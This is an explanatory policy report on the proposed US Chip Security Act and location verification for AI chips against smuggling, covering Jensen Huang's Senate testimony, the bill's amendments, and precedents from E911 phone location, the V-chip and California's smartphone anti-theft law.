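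The most important change in Huang's position was on whether chips were being smuggled. In May 2025, Huang told journalists that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Huang now told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Huang said the chips were diverted after Nvidia had sold them to computer manufacturers.

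Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about chip diversion. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang replied that his earlier statements were not lies because he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He also said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

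Nvidia's simplest argument against location checks was that nobody was smuggling its chips, which would make even a cheap and reliable check pointless. Once its chief executive agreed that smuggling was happening, Nvidia could no longer argue this, and the useful questions were which checks would reduce smuggling and what they would cost.

Huang told senators that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Nvidia had claimed much less a year earlier, when it confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Huang also warned that some customers or countries might not accept the technology. By his account, the remaining difficulty lies more with buyers and governments than with engineering, but he had an obvious interest in presenting Nvidia's product as the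 solution.

Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, including to customers who may have links to China's military. Huang replied that knowing the end users was a real problem because "they're not my customers". O'Grady had raised much the same difficulty about the chip in Singapore, since Nvidia may learn where its chip is and still not know who is using it.

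Nvidia stopped selling chips to Megaspeed in June 2025 after visits to the company's data centers. Huang told Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes, Mollman reports. These inspections gave Nvidia a reason to stop selling even though the chips had no location feature. But Nvidia could not make Megaspeed open the boxes, and by then the company had already received a very large number of chips. At the hearing, Huang said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed.

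The committee may soon question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who would have to write the rule. It authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

### Which objections did the later drafts answer?

The sponsors changed the bill most where the industry had a concrete complaint. For example, the trade associations said that many data centers are air-gapped. The sponsors' list has included audits and attestations since July 2025, and these fully resolve that objection if Commerce accepts them and someone is available to carry them out.

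| Objection | What the June 2026 amendment does about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is untested | Commerce studies the options first, and can accept audits | A study is not a trial in working data centers |
| 180 days is too short | Gives Commerce a year | Companies could have only 155 days after Commerce's recommendations |
| Air-gapped sites cannot comply | Lists audits and attestations | Finding enough inspectors |
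| Location checks would need new chips | Does not direct Commerce to require physical changes for them | Commerce might require other hardware later |
| The law would create kill switches | Does not direct Commerce to require them | It does not ban them outright |
| The feature could contain a security flaw | Does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that seriously weaken security | Mistakes that nobody has found yet |
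| Customers will turn to foreign chips | Offers incentives and a limited waiver | Buyers who object to any US monitoring |

The changes also made infeasibility a much weaker objection to the bill as a whole. An industry group can reasonably say that delay-based location verification is unproven, but it would have trouble saying the same of an inspector who counts chips. If the final law keeps inspections on the list, opponents would need to argue that they are too expensive or too easy to fool, rather than infeasible.

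The June text only partly addresses security. Commerce would not have to require a mechanism it knew would seriously weaken a chip's protection, but most security flaws are mistakes that nobody knew about when the product shipped. Commerce could ask for an outside security review before it accepts a firmware method, and give companies time to fix what the reviewers find.

The drafts have done the least to address foreign customers' trust. The waiver could help, but customers might already have left by the time Commerce met the conditions for using it. Better incentives would help more, because a buyer in Malaysia who got a license in two weeks instead of several months would benefit from accepting the checks.

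The Semiconductor Industry Association was still strongly opposed in June 2026, despite the softer drafts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a text more than two months earlier with no votes against it. Nvidia's position is less clear. In its November 30 announcement, the company supported legislation to put the new rules on remote access into law. On smuggling, it said only that it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration.

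## How have earlier laws that set deadlines for device features fared?

US regulators and lawmakers have set similar deadlines for phones and televisions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, required mobile carriers to locate emergency calls, but the rules were carried out years late. Congress required a program-blocking circuit in television sets, and manufacturers met the deadlines only after the FCC had postponed them. California required anti-theft locks on smartphones and kept its original deadline. These cases show what made some dates easier to meet than others, but three chosen cases can't show how often such deadlines succeed.

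### Locating emergency calls

The FCC's *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (July 1996) gave carriers until October 1, 2001, to start telling emergency dispatchers where a mobile caller was, to within 125 meters about two-thirds of the time. The carriers' trade association and public safety groups had jointly proposed the five-year schedule, as Commissioner Michael Copps pointed out in a partial dissent on the FCC website.

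The FCC expected carriers to locate callers with equipment in their networks, but other companies then found ways to do it with a GPS receiver in the phone. In a 1998 trial in King County, Washington, one such system located 74 percent of calls to within 46 meters. In 1999 the FCC gave carriers that chose this method a separate schedule that required them to start selling the phones in March 2001. They would also have to upgrade or replace the phones customers already had.

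Nokia and Motorola said this was too fast, and questioned whether manufacturers could make and test enough phones in time. They and Ericsson later asked for 18 months from when carriers announced their choice of technology. That would have put the first sales in April 2002.

The FCC rejected most of this request in its *Fourth Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2000). One company had been selling GPS chips since 1999, and Qualcomm expected to ship phone chips with GPS in early 2001. The three manufacturers did not seem to be planning any GPS phones until carriers placed firm orders. The FCC postponed the start of sales by seven months, to October 1, 2001, and the final deadline by a year, to the end of 2005.

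Each side was partly right. Sprint sold its first compliant phone on the day of the deadline, according to a commissioner's statement from the FCC (2001). Nextel had no compliant phone to sell for another year, because only Motorola made equipment for its type of network and did not have a phone ready. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Phase II Implementation Plan of Nextel Communications, Inc* (2001) let Nextel keep selling phones without the feature until December 2004, almost two years past the general deadline.

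Technology doesn't explain all of the delay. Copps complained that Verizon used technology similar to Sprint's but could sell noncompliant phones for a year longer. According to the FCC, most carriers that relied on phones to determine location had received waivers by 2003.

The last deadline was the hardest to meet because it covered phones that people already owned. By the end of 2005, 95 percent of a carrier's customers had to have a phone that could report its location. Sprint Nextel, formed by a merger that year, reached 81.3 percent, according to the FCC's *Request for Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Deadline by Sprint Nextel Corporation* (2007). Engadget's *FCC gets around to proposing fines for E911 misses* puts Alltel at 84 percent and US Cellular at 89 percent. The FCC refused to give Sprint Nextel two more years. It proposed fines totaling $2.8 million for the three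 companies, according to Fierce Network's *US carriers face fines over emergency phone rule*.

Part of Sprint Nextel's shortfall came from a software fault. On July 18, 2004, a hidden defect disabled the location feature on about 4.7 million Nextel phones. To distribute a fix, Nextel and Motorola wrote to every affected customer at least twice, sent out 2.14 million free update kits and offered to install the update in stores. More than 15 months later, most affected customers had still not updated or returned their phones. Sprint Nextel calculated that it would have reached 88 percent without the defect, so it would have missed the deadline anyway.

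Nextel's case is the most useful one for anyone planning a firmware update for AI chips. Its customers had no reason to resist the fix, but little reason to hurry. Operators of AI chips might be just as slow, although data centers' professional staff should make updates easier than they were for millions of phone owners.

In the *Hatfield Report*, a review of the program, Dale Hatfield saw no real disagreement left about whether locating mobile callers was technically feasible. He saw the remaining difficulty as getting the location information into the existing 911 system. Sprint Nextel likewise argued in its defense that most emergency call centers could not yet use the location data from its phones.

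### The V-chip

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required new televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programs by rating. Congress told the FCC to set the deadline after consulting television makers, and to give them at least two years, according to the text of the act on an archived FCC page.

Television makers already had some of the technology they needed. Televisions could decode closed captions from data in an unused part of the broadcast signal, and the ratings would use the same part. Some sets also let parents block a channel at a chosen time. But makers still needed a new design for sets that could read ratings.

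In September 1997 the FCC proposed that half of all models have the V-chip by July 1998 and the rest by July 1999. Manufacturers said these dates were impossible to meet. Their trade association said a new model took 18 to 24 months, usually from January of one year to the summer of the next. It also said makers could not start until the FCC had approved both the technical standard and the rating system.

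The commissioners accepted this argument and, in the FCC's *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998), moved the dates to July 1999 and January 2000, about 16 and 22 months after the final rules. They conceded that the second date did not fit the manufacturers' design cycle, but thought nearly two years was enough.

The FCC had also suggested giving makers of digital televisions only 180 days from the final rules, the same period as in the first Chip Security Act. The makers replied that they had already fixed the specifications of their first digital sets, and one trade group asked for 18 months after the digital standard was final. The FCC dropped the 180-day deadline and set the same dates for digital sets as for other televisions.

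Manufacturers met the new dates, but that did not make parents use the V-chip. In 1999 the manufacturers' association reported that its members were on schedule for both dates, according to Widescreen Review, and by April 2000 the V-chip was standard in all new sets of the required size, according to the FCC (2000). In a recent survey, however, 39 percent of parents had never heard of it. The Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that using the V-chip was optional and that some people doubted it was reducing the amount of violence children saw.

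Owners of older televisions could buy a separate box. One company planned to sell boxes within a few months of the final rules, and FCC officials expected them to sell for about $50, according to Next TV's *FCC Approves V-Chip, TV Ratings*. The FCC thought companies could make the boxes quickly because they did only one job. Putting a separate security processor next to an AI chip is attractive for the same reason, although the processor would have to resist tampering, which would make it much harder to build than a box that reads ratings.

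### Anti-theft locks on smartphones

California had the shortest deadline of the three. Senator Mark Leno introduced the bill in February 2014, and the governor signed it on August 25, according to the California Senate's *SB 962* (2014). The law required smartphones made on or after July 1, 2015, and sold in the state to include a way to make a stolen phone useless to anyone but an authorized user. Manufacturers had 310 days from the signing to comply.

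The bill's first draft would have covered every phone sold from January 1, 2015. In the spring, legislators delayed the deadline by six months and limited the bill to newly manufactured phones, so stores could sell their existing stock.

Phone makers could meet the requirement with software, hardware or both, and most of the large ones were already close to doing so. Apple had added Activation Lock in the fall of 2013, and an Android version followed in early 2014, according to Government Technology's *Smartphone Kill Switch Law Effective in California July 1*. Sixteen companies, including Apple, Google and Samsung, had also signed a voluntary pledge to put free anti-theft tools on new US models after July 1, 2015, the same date as in the law.

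The industry therefore focused on objections other than feasibility. A coalition of opponents said that the bill was unnecessary and would reduce customers' choice, and that problems would arise if each state wrote its own rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wrote a letter opposing the bill, partly because such features already existed (EFF, 2014).

The California legislature's staff worried about the deadline. In *SB 962* (2014), the Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection estimated that companies might have only seven or eight months after the bill was signed. The committee suggested asking each company which of its phones already complied and how long it would need to redesign the others. Asking this is more useful than asking whether the technology is feasible, because companies would have to answer with specific products and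 dates.

The Assembly later added an exemption for older models, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 962* (2014). The law did not apply to a model introduced before 2015 if the company could not reasonably reengineer it, for example because the phone could not accept the update. The deadline did not change, and it was still in the California Business and Professions Code's *Section 22761* (2017) two years after the law took effect.

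Government Technology also repeated figures showing that smartphone thefts had fallen by 40 percent in London, 22 percent in San Francisco and 16 percent in New York since the locks appeared. These declines can't be credited to the law, because USA Today had published the figures before the law took effect, and two of the cities are outside California. The locks may not be the only cause, since San Francisco's transit agency reported a 77 percent drop in smartphone thefts after it paid for more police patrols.

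### Comparing the three

| | Emergency-call location | V-chip | Smartphone locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice from the first law or order | Five years | Almost four years until all new sets had to comply | 310 days |
| Notice from detailed requirements | About 18 months for the first GPS phones | About 16 months for half of models, 22 for the rest | 310 days |
| New hardware? | Yes, for GPS phones | Yes, or a separate box | Mostly software |
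| What companies already had | Successful trials, and GPS chips on sale | Caption decoders and simple channel blocking | Working locks on major brands |
| What they said about feasibility | Too fast; 18 months needed | First dates "impossible to meet" | Mandate unnecessary |
| What happened to the date | The FCC moved it, then granted waivers; several carriers missed the final one | The FCC moved it once, and makers met it | It held |

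The deadline held where companies had already shipped the feature and could add it with software, but deadlines slipped where companies needed new hardware. The longest delays came where a carrier depended on a single supplier that was not ready.

Location verification on AI chips differs from these earlier features because smugglers have a reason to defeat it. Someone calling 911 usually wants the dispatcher to find them, and parents choose whether to use the V-chip. The FCC let television makers decide how to stop children from getting around the V-chip's block.

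The smartphone lock is a closer comparison because it has to work against a thief. California required the lock to survive a factory reset and a return to older software, and a chip would similarly need rollback protection. But the phone's rightful owner turns on the lock before the theft and keeps the password, whereas a smuggler may be the chip's legal owner and control the server and its network connection from the first day. The phone lock also works by disabling the phone, which the sponsors of the Chip Security Act have avoided requiring for chips.

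All three rules also applied to products for sale in the United States, where officials could buy one and test it. Diverted chips are abroad, in buildings that inspectors may not be able to enter. The precedents are therefore better evidence of how fast companies can ship a feature than of whether the feature will catch violators.

### What they suggest for AI chips

None of the three cases supports a 180-day deadline for a feature that companies have not already built. The only deadline that short was proposed for digital televisions, and the FCC abandoned it. California gave companies 310 days for a feature that Apple had released about a year before the governor signed the law. When Senator Cotton introduced his bill in May 2025, no chipmaker had yet released a location check for AI chips.

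A one-year deadline is more plausible for Nvidia's recent chips, because customers have been able to install Fleet Intelligence since May 2026. Phone makers were in a similar position when California passed its law, but Nvidia has not shown that its check would work against a dishonest operator. If AMD has to start from scratch, it could be closer to Motorola's position in 2001. A rule that assumed every chipmaker was as far along as Nvidia might leave AMD's customers in the same position as Nextel's.

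The one-year deadline would also give companies less time in practice than California's 310 days. The California law described what a phone had to do, so companies could start work the day the governor signed it. Under the June amendment, chipmakers might have only 155 days after Commerce's recommendations, and might not see a final rule until the last of those days. Television makers refused to start designing without final rules. Chipmakers could do the same, and would have more reason to if Commerce wanted something unusual.

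Commerce could reduce this problem by publishing a technical standard early, or by accepting audits until the firmware is ready. The FCC did something similar for the carrier VoiceStream in 2000. VoiceStream had until the end of 2001 to use its network to locate two-thirds of calls to within 1,000 meters. It could introduce more accurate phones in the meantime, and new phones had to locate the same share of calls to within 50 meters by October 2003.
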